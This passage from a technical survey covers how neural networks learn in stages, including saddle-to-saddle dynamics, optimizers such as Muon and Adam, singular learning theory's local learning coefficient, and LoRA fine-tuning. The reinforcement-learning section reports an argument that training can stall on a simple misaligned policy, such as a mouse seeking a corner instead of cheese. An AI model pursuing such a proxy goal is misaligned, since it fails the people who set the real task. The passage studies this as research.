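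Staged learning does not strictly require tiny starting weights. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks from large weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation. The loss fell at once, and plateaus appeared later. The weights have to start near an invariant manifold with too few units for the task, and tiny weights are only one way to meet that condition. This weaker condition is the relevant one for fine-tuning, because pretrained weights are not tiny. When the manifold had exactly enough units, the loss fell in one smooth exponential curve even though the network was learning new features, so a smooth curve does not prove that training is in the lazy regime.

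### The first escape in deep networks, and the later ones

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study how a deep ReLU network initialised with small random weights leaves the saddle at zero. The weights first turn towards an escape direction, then grow along it without turning further. The paper proves that in the fastest escape direction the later layers are nearly rank one. In layer $\ell$, counted from the input, all singular values except the largest together contribute a share of at most order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to the sum of squared singular values. This bound tightens slowly, roughly halving when $\ell$ quadruples.

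The early layers may need more than one mode, even in the first step. Bantzis and colleagues give the example of a three-layer network fitting eight evenly spaced points on a circle, with targets that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. The best direction with rank one in every layer has an escape speed of $\sqrt2-1 \approx 0.41$, while a direction with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to find the rank-two direction.

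In a six-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, one dominant singular value appeared in every layer after the first saddle, and a second appeared towards the end of training. The theorem covers only the first event. Nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction, that the layers stay nearly rank-one until the next saddle, or that each later escape adds one to the rank. Finding the fastest direction can be intractable in the worst case. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the quantity that grows is the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the whole function can pass at some intermediate point. If they are right, counting singular modes in the layers near the input would overstate how much the network has learned.

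In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) proved part of what happens at later saddles. They consider networks where scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor, and saddles where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If training comes close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the weights of these neurons remain small but settle on a direction. In experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same type. Kumar and Haupt did not prove that step, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem for deeper networks.

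The length of the first plateau is better understood. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) derived it for deep networks with smooth activation functions in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. Suppose that the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary scale. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the plateau's length does not grow if $r=1$, grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r=2$, and grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^{\,r-2}$ if $r \ge 3$. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor.

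Their other result counts against mode-by-mode learning. The target in their setting is a sum of several nonlinear features. If the network has a single output, all the features begin to grow together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance, instead of each causing its own departure from the saddle. This agrees with the linear theory, because a matrix with one row has only one singular mode. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, so the result does not rule out stages there, but it does show that features a person would list separately need not have separate stages.

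### Order from dependence

In all these results, a component's strength or its starting size determines when the network learns it. With nonlinear targets, the order can also depend on whether the network must learn one component before it can detect another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this dependence with a quantity called the leap.

Suppose each input consists of $d$ random values, every one either $+1$ or $-1$, and the target depends on only four of them. Compare two targets:

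$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4 .$$

The product on the right is $+1$ when an even number of the four values are $-1$. Knowing three of the values gives no information about the product, so the network has to find all four variables together. In the sum on the left, $z_1$ by itself is correlated with the target. Once the network has learned $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ detectable, and each later term does the same for the next variable.

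The leap is the largest number of new variables that the network must find at once when it learns the terms in the most favourable order. It is 1 for the sum and 4 for the product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh example at each step, needs about $d$ steps for a leap of 1 and about $d^{\,L-1}$ steps for a leap of $L \ge 2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$, SGD would need on the order of a hundred steps for the sum and a million for the product, even though the sum includes the product as one of its terms.

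In one of their experiments, the target had four terms with equal coefficients, involving the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the terms in that order, and the test error fell in separate drops. Since the coefficients were equal, the order must have come from how each term builds on the one before. The proof covers a narrower case than the conjecture. It applies to a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and to two-layer networks whose layers are trained one at a time, and it establishes staged learning only when successive leaps get larger.

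For assistants, the leap suggests an order that would hold across seeds and not depend on singular values. For example, a model that can't yet recognise a harmful request can hardly learn to refuse only harmful ones. But pretraining may already have supplied many of these prerequisites, in which case the leaps left for fine-tuning are small and do little to determine the order.

### Rank growth in transformers

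*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) combines a proof for a simplified transformer with measurements on ordinary ones. In the simplified version, all attention matrices are diagonal and only the attention weights are trained, using gradient flow from initial weights of a very small size $\alpha$. The rest of the network may be nonlinear as long as it is smooth.

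Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that this model learns in stages. As in a two-layer linear network, smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops between them. At each drop, the rank of at most one head increases, and by at most one. The proof also assumes that no two entries become active at the same moment and that certain stability conditions hold, which the team checked on a single toy attention head. Like Pesme and Flammarion's conjecture, the proof does not cover the logistic loss in DPO.

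The team dropped most of these restrictions in its measurements. It used Adam to train vision transformers on three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models had full matrices and ordinary starting weights. For each attention head, the team subtracted the starting matrices from the current ones and computed the stable rank of the difference, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Stable rank is another continuous version of effective rank. For the matrix $M$ with strengths 3 and 1, it is $10/9$, or about 1.1.

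The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. Smaller starting weights made it lower still. This supports the claim that training adds a low-rank change whose rank grows over time. It is weaker evidence that modes arrive one by one, because stable rank also rises if many weak modes grow together while the strongest stays constant. In the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, individual eigenvalues grew at different times, most clearly when the starting weights were small. All of these models started from random weights, so the results do not show what happens when fine-tuning begins from a trained model.

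### Skills as modes

To get from modes to behaviours, one has to say which part of the network's function a behaviour corresponds to. Nam and colleagues describe a model, from their own earlier work, that makes the simplest choice and treats each skill as one mode:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k(x).$$

The function $g_k(x)$ gives the right answer, $+1$ or $-1$, on inputs that call for skill $k$ and zero on all others. The network has these functions from the start and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. Every skill has the same target strength $S$. The mode equation then holds for each skill separately, except that the rate is multiplied by $p_k$, the share of training examples that call for the skill. If all the products $a_kb_k$ start at $u_0$, skill $k$ is half learned at about

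$$t_k \approx \frac{\ln(S/u_0)}{2\,S\,p_k}.$$

With $S=1$ and $u_0 = 0.000001$, a skill that occurs in 10% of examples is half learned at $t = 69$, and one that occurs in 1% at $t = 691$. Going from 10% to 90% learned also takes ten times as long for the rarer skill, 220 units of time instead of 22. Measured in training steps, rare skills therefore emerge later and more gradually.

Nam and colleagues tested the model on multitask sparse parity. Each input has a tag that selects one of many tasks, followed by a string of bits, and the answer is whether a few particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. The task frequencies follow a power law, so a few tasks are common and most are rare. A two-layer ReLU network trained on this problem has no built-in skill functions, but the model, calibrated on the first skill alone, closely predicted when the network would acquire the others and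 how the skills depended on the amount of data and the size of the network. Nam and colleagues attribute the model's accuracy to the spread of the frequencies. The network largely finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next, so the skills hardly interfere.

This is the closest the theory comes to predicting the order in which behaviours emerge, and it can be tested. Doubling the share of refusal examples in the fine-tuning data should halve the time refusal takes to emerge, and could make it emerge before another behaviour. However, the theory's assumptions fit chat assistants poorly. The parity tasks do not overlap, are similarly hard, and are all learned from scratch. A chat assistant may have to be both honest and helpful in the same answer, and a refusal can improve safety while reducing helpfulness. The pretrained model may also have partly learned one behaviour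 already and lack another.

### Muon and the loss of staging

The theory described so far assumes gradient flow or some form of SGD. The training dynamics are different under Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon takes a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so weak and strong modes get updates of about equal size.

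Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examine a simplified version of Muon that omits the running average and sets the singular values exactly. In a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights, both weights of a mode grow at a constant rate, so the mode's strength is $u = t^2$ until it reaches its target. If the target is the matrix $M$, the weak mode finishes at $t=1$ and the strong one at $t = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, which reverses the order under gradient flow. There is also no plateau, because growth no longer slows down near zero. Under simplifying assumptions, Dragutinović and colleagues also proved that in linear attention, gradient flow activates one head at a time, whereas simplified Muon trains all heads together.

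They then trained ordinary nonlinear networks with the full optimizer. In one experiment, every image of a handwritten digit contained a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Muon started using the pixel early, while SGD relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer. By the end of training, the SGD network depended more on the shape and the Muon network more on the pixel, although both had seen the same data. When the pixel was bright enough, the pattern reversed, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first.

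Another experiment trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, the model handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on −2. The optimizer can therefore affect both the order in which a network learns and the solution it ends up with.

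### How small batches restore the order

The simplified theory of Muon uses the exact gradient over all the data. In practice, each step uses only a batch of examples, which adds noise to the gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can restore the sequential order of learning.

For a single mode, Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 both become 1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 before taking the sign, the result is sometimes $+1$ and sometimes $-1$. Its average is 0.08 for the smaller gradient and 0.24 for the larger one, so the average update is again nearly proportional to the gradient.

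For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average motion

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{u}\,(s-u),$$

after a rescaling of time. Stronger modes now come first again, but the factor $\sqrt u$ slows growth near zero much less than the factor $u$ in the equation for gradient flow. If both modes of $M$ start from almost nothing, they reach half strength at $t = 1.02$ and $t = 1.76$. The weak mode passes 10% at $t = 0.65$, long before the strong one reaches 90% at $t = 2.10$, so the noise restores the order without restoring a plateau. More layers separate the modes further. In a matrix reconstruction experiment, small batches produced clearer delays than this equation predicts, perhaps because the theory treats the noise as equally strong in all directions.

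Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a 162-million-parameter language model from scratch with Muon. Quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the summed effective rank of its matrices from about 42,928 to 43,182, an increase of 0.6%. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of the product of query and key matrices rose by about 42% across the range of batch sizes. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the ranks were measured at the end of training, and a lower final rank does not show that the modes were learned in sequence.

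### What is known for Adam

Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as weights with large ones. Muon treats singular modes similarly, but the effects can be very different.

Suppose the gradient of a weight matrix is $M$. Gradient descent changes the two modes in the ratio 3 to 1, and Muon changes them equally. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each entry. All four entries of $M$ are positive, so the step is a multiple of the all-ones matrix, which contains the strong mode and none of the weak one. In coordinates aligned with its modes, the same gradient is a diagonal matrix with two nonzero entries, and Adam's first step changes both modes equally. Adam can thus exaggerate the difference between modes or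 remove it, depending on how the modes lie relative to the individual weights, so the strengths of the modes are not enough to predict the order in which they are learned in an Adam run.

The experimental evidence on whether the optimizer matters is mixed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured gradual growth in stable rank in GPT-2 and the vision transformers under Adam, and found similar growth with SGD. Adam therefore does not prevent a low-rank change from building up over time. In the experiment with digits and pixels, however, Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam on digits without the pixel, which suggests that networks learn the features differently under the two optimizers.

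Batch noise may also matter for Adam. On diagonal matrices, Muon's operation reduces to taking the sign of each entry, as Adam does without its running averages. Jacobs and Burkholz used this sign update to train a 20-layer diagonal network on a target with five nonzero coefficients. With the full dataset at every step, the network reached a low loss but spread its weight over many coefficients. With small batches or added noise, it found the five correct ones. In practice, Adam keeps its running averages and works on full matrices, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning runs.

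## Singular learning theory and the measurement of stages

Singular learning theory offers a second account of stages, which doesn't require a linear network or tiny starting weights. "Singular" here describes a model in which many weight settings give the same function, and is unrelated to the singular modes of a matrix. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, and researchers now use it to divide neural network training into stages.

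### The local learning coefficient

A single mode of a two-layer linear network is already singular in this sense. Its output depends only on the product $ab$, so if the target strength is 1, the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all fit perfectly. The settings that minimise the loss form a curve, and moving along it leaves the loss unchanged.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom of this kind a solution has. Take a local minimum $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

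$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and the multiplicity $m$ is a less important correction. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe $\lambda$ as the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated excess loss halves.

If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, the volume shrinks as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. A direction adds nothing to $\lambda$ if the loss is constant along it, and adds 1/4 instead of 1/2 if the loss rises as the fourth power. The mode above has two weights but only one constrained direction, so its LLC is 1/2. Two solutions with the same number of weights can therefore differ greatly in complexity.

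### When the more complex solution wins

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings, the posterior, and updates it with each example. After $n$ examples, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ over that region, weighted by the prior, where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples. Two things determine the size of this integral. The best setting in the region contributes a factor of $e^{-nL}$, and the volume of settings that are nearly as good, with a loss within about $1/n$ of the best, contributes a factor of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the integral is the region's free energy,

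$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n .$$

The posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. The term $nL$ grows faster than $\lambda \log n$, so a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in complexity.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A and an LLC higher by 5. B has the lower free energy once $0.01\,n > 5\ln n$, or $n/\ln n > 500$, which happens at about 4,170 examples. At 3,000 examples, the odds favour A by more than 20,000 to 1. At 5,000, they favour B by more than 1,600 to 1. The odds shift from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B between about 3,640 and 4,690 examples, so the switch takes far fewer examples than the period before it. If B's loss were only 0.001 lower, the switch would come at about 54,500 examples.

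This calculation ignores terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including the effect of the prior, which can delay or prevent a switch. These terms also allow a switch to a simpler solution. If two solutions have equal loss but the prior favours the more complex one, the simpler one overtakes it as the data accumulate. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call a switch to lower loss and higher LLC a Type-A transition, and a switch to lower LLC at equal loss a Type-B transition.

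### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes how a Bayesian posterior changes as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of weights step by step. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. A posterior covers every region of weight space at once, so it can shift between distant regions. Gradient descent has to travel through the weights in between, and there may be no downhill path.

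Wang and Murfet describe the idea that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours as an unproven hypothesis. In a more specific version, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, each sudden transition in training between two regions corresponds to a switch of the posterior between the same two regions. This version has some support from small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, cite an experiment in which both the posterior and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data.

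### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a large network, so researchers sample. They start at a checkpoint $w^*$, take many small gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards $w^*$, and record how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb E\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big].$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the sampler can move far without raising it, and the LLC estimate is low. The true LLC of deep linear networks is computable, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses these networks to benchmark samplers.

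The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) calculate the effect on the estimate for a single weight with a quadratic loss in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. When the pull is negligible, a checkpoint at distance $b$ from the minimum gives an estimate of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 n\beta b^2$. With $n\beta = 100$, this is 0.5 at the minimum, zero at a distance of 0.1 and −1.5 at a distance of 0.2, although a true LLC cannot be negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by strengthening the pull. But a stronger pull makes the estimate depend more on the sampler's settings, so changes along an LLC curve are more informative than its absolute values.

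### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues followed the LLC through the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers, both of them attention layers. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The team smoothed each LLC curve, marked a stage boundary wherever it flattened, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. Both models had five stages. Those of the language model were:

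| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads complete the induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The heads that later formed the circuit began to pass information to each other in the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This resembles silent alignment in linear networks, where the directions of the weights settle before the loss falls.

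The regression model ignored its prompt for the first 1,000 steps and learned to use it by step 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show such clear boundaries. The evidence is still correlational. The team searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries and found none for the last stage of either model.

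The LLC also fell in three of the ten stages: the language model's third and the regression model's third and fourth. In the regression model, many weights in the normalisation layers dropped to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no current theory explains these falls. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics in linear networks and the standard examples of posterior switches both describe growing complexity.

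Wang and Murfet provide evidence from interventions on training data. In a 3-million-weight language model, they estimated how strongly each training token affected the induction circuit. Giving the relevant tokens more weight made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. An algorithm that checks nesting and one that only counts brackets both reach zero loss on the training data. Reweighting the data to raise the LLC of one algorithm changed the share of models that learned each. This supports the prediction that training favours low-LLC solutions among equally good ones, but the experiment tests which solution a model learns rather than when it learns it.

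### A staircase in reinforcement learning

RLHF trains on rewards, which the original theorem does not cover. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem by replacing the loss with regret $G$, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best achievable one. The switch now comes at $n/\log n = \delta\lambda/\delta G$, where $n$ is the number of episodes rather than examples, and $\delta\lambda$ and $\delta G$ are the differences in LLC and regret. The proof assumes, roughly, that no episode can beat the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds in deterministic environments. For solutions that are only locally optimal, the proof also needs a condition that one has to check case by case.

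Their experiment used a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid, with a larger reward for arriving sooner. A convolutional network learned the task by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable when high rewards follow them. In the main setting, the cheese's position was random in 60% of episodes, and in the rest the cheese was in the top-left corner. Training went through three phases:

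1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Regret fell quickly at each transition while the LLC rose. Over 25 seeds, the mean LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have sought the corner instead of the cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that the same trade-off could leave a trained agent with a simple, misaligned policy when the better policy is much more complex.

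The team also varied the share of random positions and the penalty for delay, in 12 combinations with 14 or 15 seeds each. All models entered the first phase early, but in two combinations with a weak penalty for delay, no run passed through the second, and in a third only some did. The main setting had the largest proportion of runs that showed both transitions. So even a reproducible order may apply only to a particular mix of data and rewards.

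Elliott and colleagues had made two qualitative predictions, that regret would drop suddenly and that the LLC would rise at each drop. The last policy depends on the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, while the first depends on neither, so many theories would predict that the last constrains more weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the LLC tracks the complexity of a policy than that the formula gives the right timing.

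### Which examples matter at which stage

Lee and colleagues derived a different prediction, about influence: how the loss on one example changes when another gets more weight in training. They measure it as minus the covariance of the two losses under the posterior. During a switch, the posterior is split between two regions, which adds a term to the covariance,

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j ,$$

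where $\pi$ is the share of the posterior in the first region and $\Delta_i$ is the difference in example $i$'s loss between the regions. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the split is even and about 0.01 when one region has 99%. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most of all for examples that the two solutions treat differently, and it may change sign.

The first test used a two-layer linear network of the kind that Saxe and colleagues solved, trained on eight plants and animals. Giving the dog more weight early in training helped the network learn the sparrow, since both are animals, but later hindered it, because the network was then learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern, and removing an example for a short period had the largest effect when that period matched the peak in its influence. However, Lee and colleagues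 also derived the influence curves from the growth of singular modes, so the experiment does not favour the Bayesian explanation over the linear one.

They then examined Pythia, a family of open language models with public pretraining checkpoints. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to change around step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then fell, consistent with earlier findings on when Pythia models develop induction circuits. The influence between opening and closing delimiters changed sign. In a small language model, giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the circuit was starting to form than earlier in training. If fine-tuning has similar stages, the effect of a batch of refusal examples would depend on when it comes in training, and shuffling the data could change the order in which behaviours emerge.

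### Measurements in a billion-parameter model

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended LLC estimates to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, as Ji and colleagues note, but no one had checked estimates at that scale against mechanisms identified by other means. Ji and colleagues made this check for Pythia-1B. They used interventions to identify 26 components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) that help the model close nested brackets, then measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

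They found that the standard sampler, at its usual settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this overwhelmed the information from the loss. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, ordinary quadratic curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. The next correction was typically about 0.03% of the total, so the higher-order effects that distinguish singular learning theory from simpler measures had little effect on the estimate.

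Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, because pairing each component with the median removal effect of all components gave 0.50. The count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in removal effects among the 26 components in the circuit, compared with 0.47 among the other 118. Ji and colleagues suggest that a circuit component grows by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which would not change the count. A behaviour could likewise strengthen during fine-tuning without a visible step in the LLC.

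Pythia-1B also learned to close brackets gradually and only in part, reaching about 60% accuracy. The study therefore tests whether geometry matches mechanism, but not whether the LLC detects abrupt stages at this scale.

### How the two theories differ

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a stage is a period near a saddle point. In singular learning theory, a stage is a range of sample sizes over which one region holds most of the posterior, and the formula assumes that this region surrounds a local minimum. The plateaus of a linear network lie near saddles, so they fit only the first definition.

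The theories also differ on timing. In a linear network, the wait before a mode is learned depends on the mode's strength, the size of the starting weights and the optimizer. The free-energy formula uses only differences in loss and LLC, with the prior as a minor correction. It cannot explain why simplified Muon removes the plateaus from a linear network, because changing the optimizer does not change the loss or the LLC of any solution. It is also unclear what $n$, the number of examples, should be during training. Lee and colleagues trained a linear network on the same eight items at every step and it still learned in stages, so the number of steps can stand in for $n$ only by analogy.

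A plateau with no downhill direction would be evidence against the saddle account. So would a plateau in a linear network with small starting weights, if its length did not depend on the size of those weights. The most demanding test of singular learning theory would be to measure the loss and LLC on both sides of a transition, calculate the critical sample size and compare it with the observed timing. Repeated failures would be evidence against the posterior as a model of training, but not against the theorem. A falling LLC is weaker evidence against the theory, because researchers can call it a Type-B transition. But because the theory allows the LLC to rise or fall, a rise is also weaker evidence for it.

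Both theories predict that models learn simple solutions before complex ones. Steps in an LLC curve could therefore support the claims that behaviours emerge abruptly and in a fixed order, but not the claim that they emerge one singular mode at a time, because the LLC does not measure the number of modes.

### The missing measurement for fine-tuning

No published study appears to have tracked the LLC during SFT or preference optimization. The closest work is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which sampled the posterior around a trained reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used the samples to estimate how each training pair affected the loss on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs to reduce the model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where style favoured the wrong answer,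 and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it favoured the right one. Posterior sampling can thus guide preference training at this scale, but samples around one finished model cannot show whether it learned in stages.

An LLC curve for DPO would be hard to interpret. Training starts from an SFT model, which is generally not a minimum of the preference loss, so the first estimates could be negative. Later checkpoints may not approach a minimum either, because the logistic loss can keep falling. The estimates also depend on the choice of loss, because the same weights can be tightly constrained under next-token prediction and loosely constrained under a preference loss.

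## What changes when training starts from a pretrained model

The main objection to applying the theory to fine-tuning is that the plateaus of the solved linear network come from starting weights near zero, while a pretrained model starts far from zero. It may already refuse some requests and answer many questions correctly. Solving the same equations from other starting points shows that pretraining can remove a plateau, leave it in place or change which component is learned first, depending on where the network stores what it has already learned.

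### How a head start changes timing and order

In the example with modes of strengths 3 and 1, both modes started at one millionth and reached half strength at $t=2.49$ and $t=6.91$. Suppose instead that pretraining has already brought both to 0.2. A mode that starts at $u_0$ reaches half strength at

$$t = \frac{\ln(s/u_0 - 1)}{2s},$$

which is now 0.44 for the strong mode and 0.69 for the weak one. The loss falls from 4.24 to 0.94 by $t=0.5$ and to 0.07 by $t=1$. The strong mode still gets there first, but the plateaus have almost vanished.

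If only the weak mode has the head start and the strong one still starts at one millionth, the order reverses. The weak mode is 90% learned at $t=1.79$, while the strong one does not reach 10% until $t=2.12$. The loss curve would barely show the reversal, because the weak mode accounts for only 0.32 of the initial loss of 4.82. Similarly, an SFT model that already refuses some harmful requests but almost never admits ignorance could learn to refuse first, even if the preference data favour admitting ignorance more strongly.

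The model's behaviour before fine-tuning is not enough to predict this. The strength of a mode is a product of two weights, $u=ab$, and 0.2 can come from $a=b=0.447$ or from $a=2$ and $b=0.1$. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4u^2$, and gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, the mode obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (s-u)\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2 + 4u^2}.$$

From the unbalanced start, the weak mode reaches half strength at $t=0.12$ instead of 0.69. Two models with identical outputs at the start of fine-tuning can therefore learn the same new component at very different speeds.

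### LoRA in one dimension

LoRA is the extreme case of imbalance, because one of its two factors starts at zero. Take a single pretrained weight $w_0$ whose best value on the new task is $w_0+\delta$. LoRA freezes $w_0$ and adds a product $ba$, with $b$ starting at 0 and $a$ at $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is a starting value, not LoRA's constant scaling factor.) The loss is $\tfrac12(\delta-ab)^2$, and $a^2-b^2$ stays at $\alpha^2$, so the learned change $u=ab$ obeys

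$$\frac{du}{dt} = (\delta-u)\sqrt{\alpha^4+4u^2}.$$

The pretrained weight has dropped out, and only the required change $\delta$ matters.

When $\alpha^2$ is much larger than $2\delta$, the square root is nearly constant and the solution is $u = \delta\,(1-e^{-\alpha^2 t})$. The change is fastest at the start and is half complete at $t=\ln 2/\alpha^2$, regardless of $\delta$. When $\alpha^2$ is much smaller than $\delta$, the equation soon reduces to the old mode equation, $du/dt = 2u(\delta-u)$, which produces a delay followed by a rapid rise. The change is half complete at about $t=\ln(4\delta/\alpha^2)/(2\delta)$, as if the mode had started at a strength of $\alpha^2/4$.

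| Starting value $\alpha$ | Half-learning time, $\delta=3$ | Half-learning time, $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 2.99 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 7.60 |

At $\alpha=3$, training is in the lazy regime and the two changes happen together. At $\alpha=0.001$, the larger change is 90% complete at $t=3.08$, and after a plateau the smaller one is only 10% complete at $t=6.50$. The value of $\alpha$, which most people who fine-tune a model never adjust, determines which pattern occurs.

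### Why standard LoRA does not start at a saddle point

The gradient of this loss with respect to $b$ is $-a(\delta-ab)$. At the start it equals $-\alpha\delta$, which is nonzero unless $\alpha$ or $\delta$ is zero. The saddle point is at $a=b=0$, and standard LoRA starts some distance away from it.

The same holds for matrices. If $G$ is the downhill gradient for the whole weight matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate, the first step of gradient descent gives

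$$B_1 = \eta\, G A_0^\top,$$

as Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, point out. They also prove that in a linear model the output directions of $B$ never leave those of $G$. The very first gradient thus limits which output directions the update can ever use.

The distance between the starting point and the saddle depends on the size of $A_0$. A common choice is to draw its entries uniformly between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this initialization for Llama and Qwen models. The $r$ rows of $A_0$ then have a total squared overlap of about $r/(3d)$ with any one input direction. For $r=16$ and $d=2{,}048$ this is 0.0026, which corresponds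 roughly to $\alpha^2$. By this estimate, a required change of strength 1 would have a plateau, while a change of 0.0001 would develop smoothly. The estimate is crude because the rest of $A_0$ points in irrelevant directions that training has to suppress, and because Adam rescales the gradients. The theory also doesn't give a value of $\delta$ for a behaviour such as refusal.

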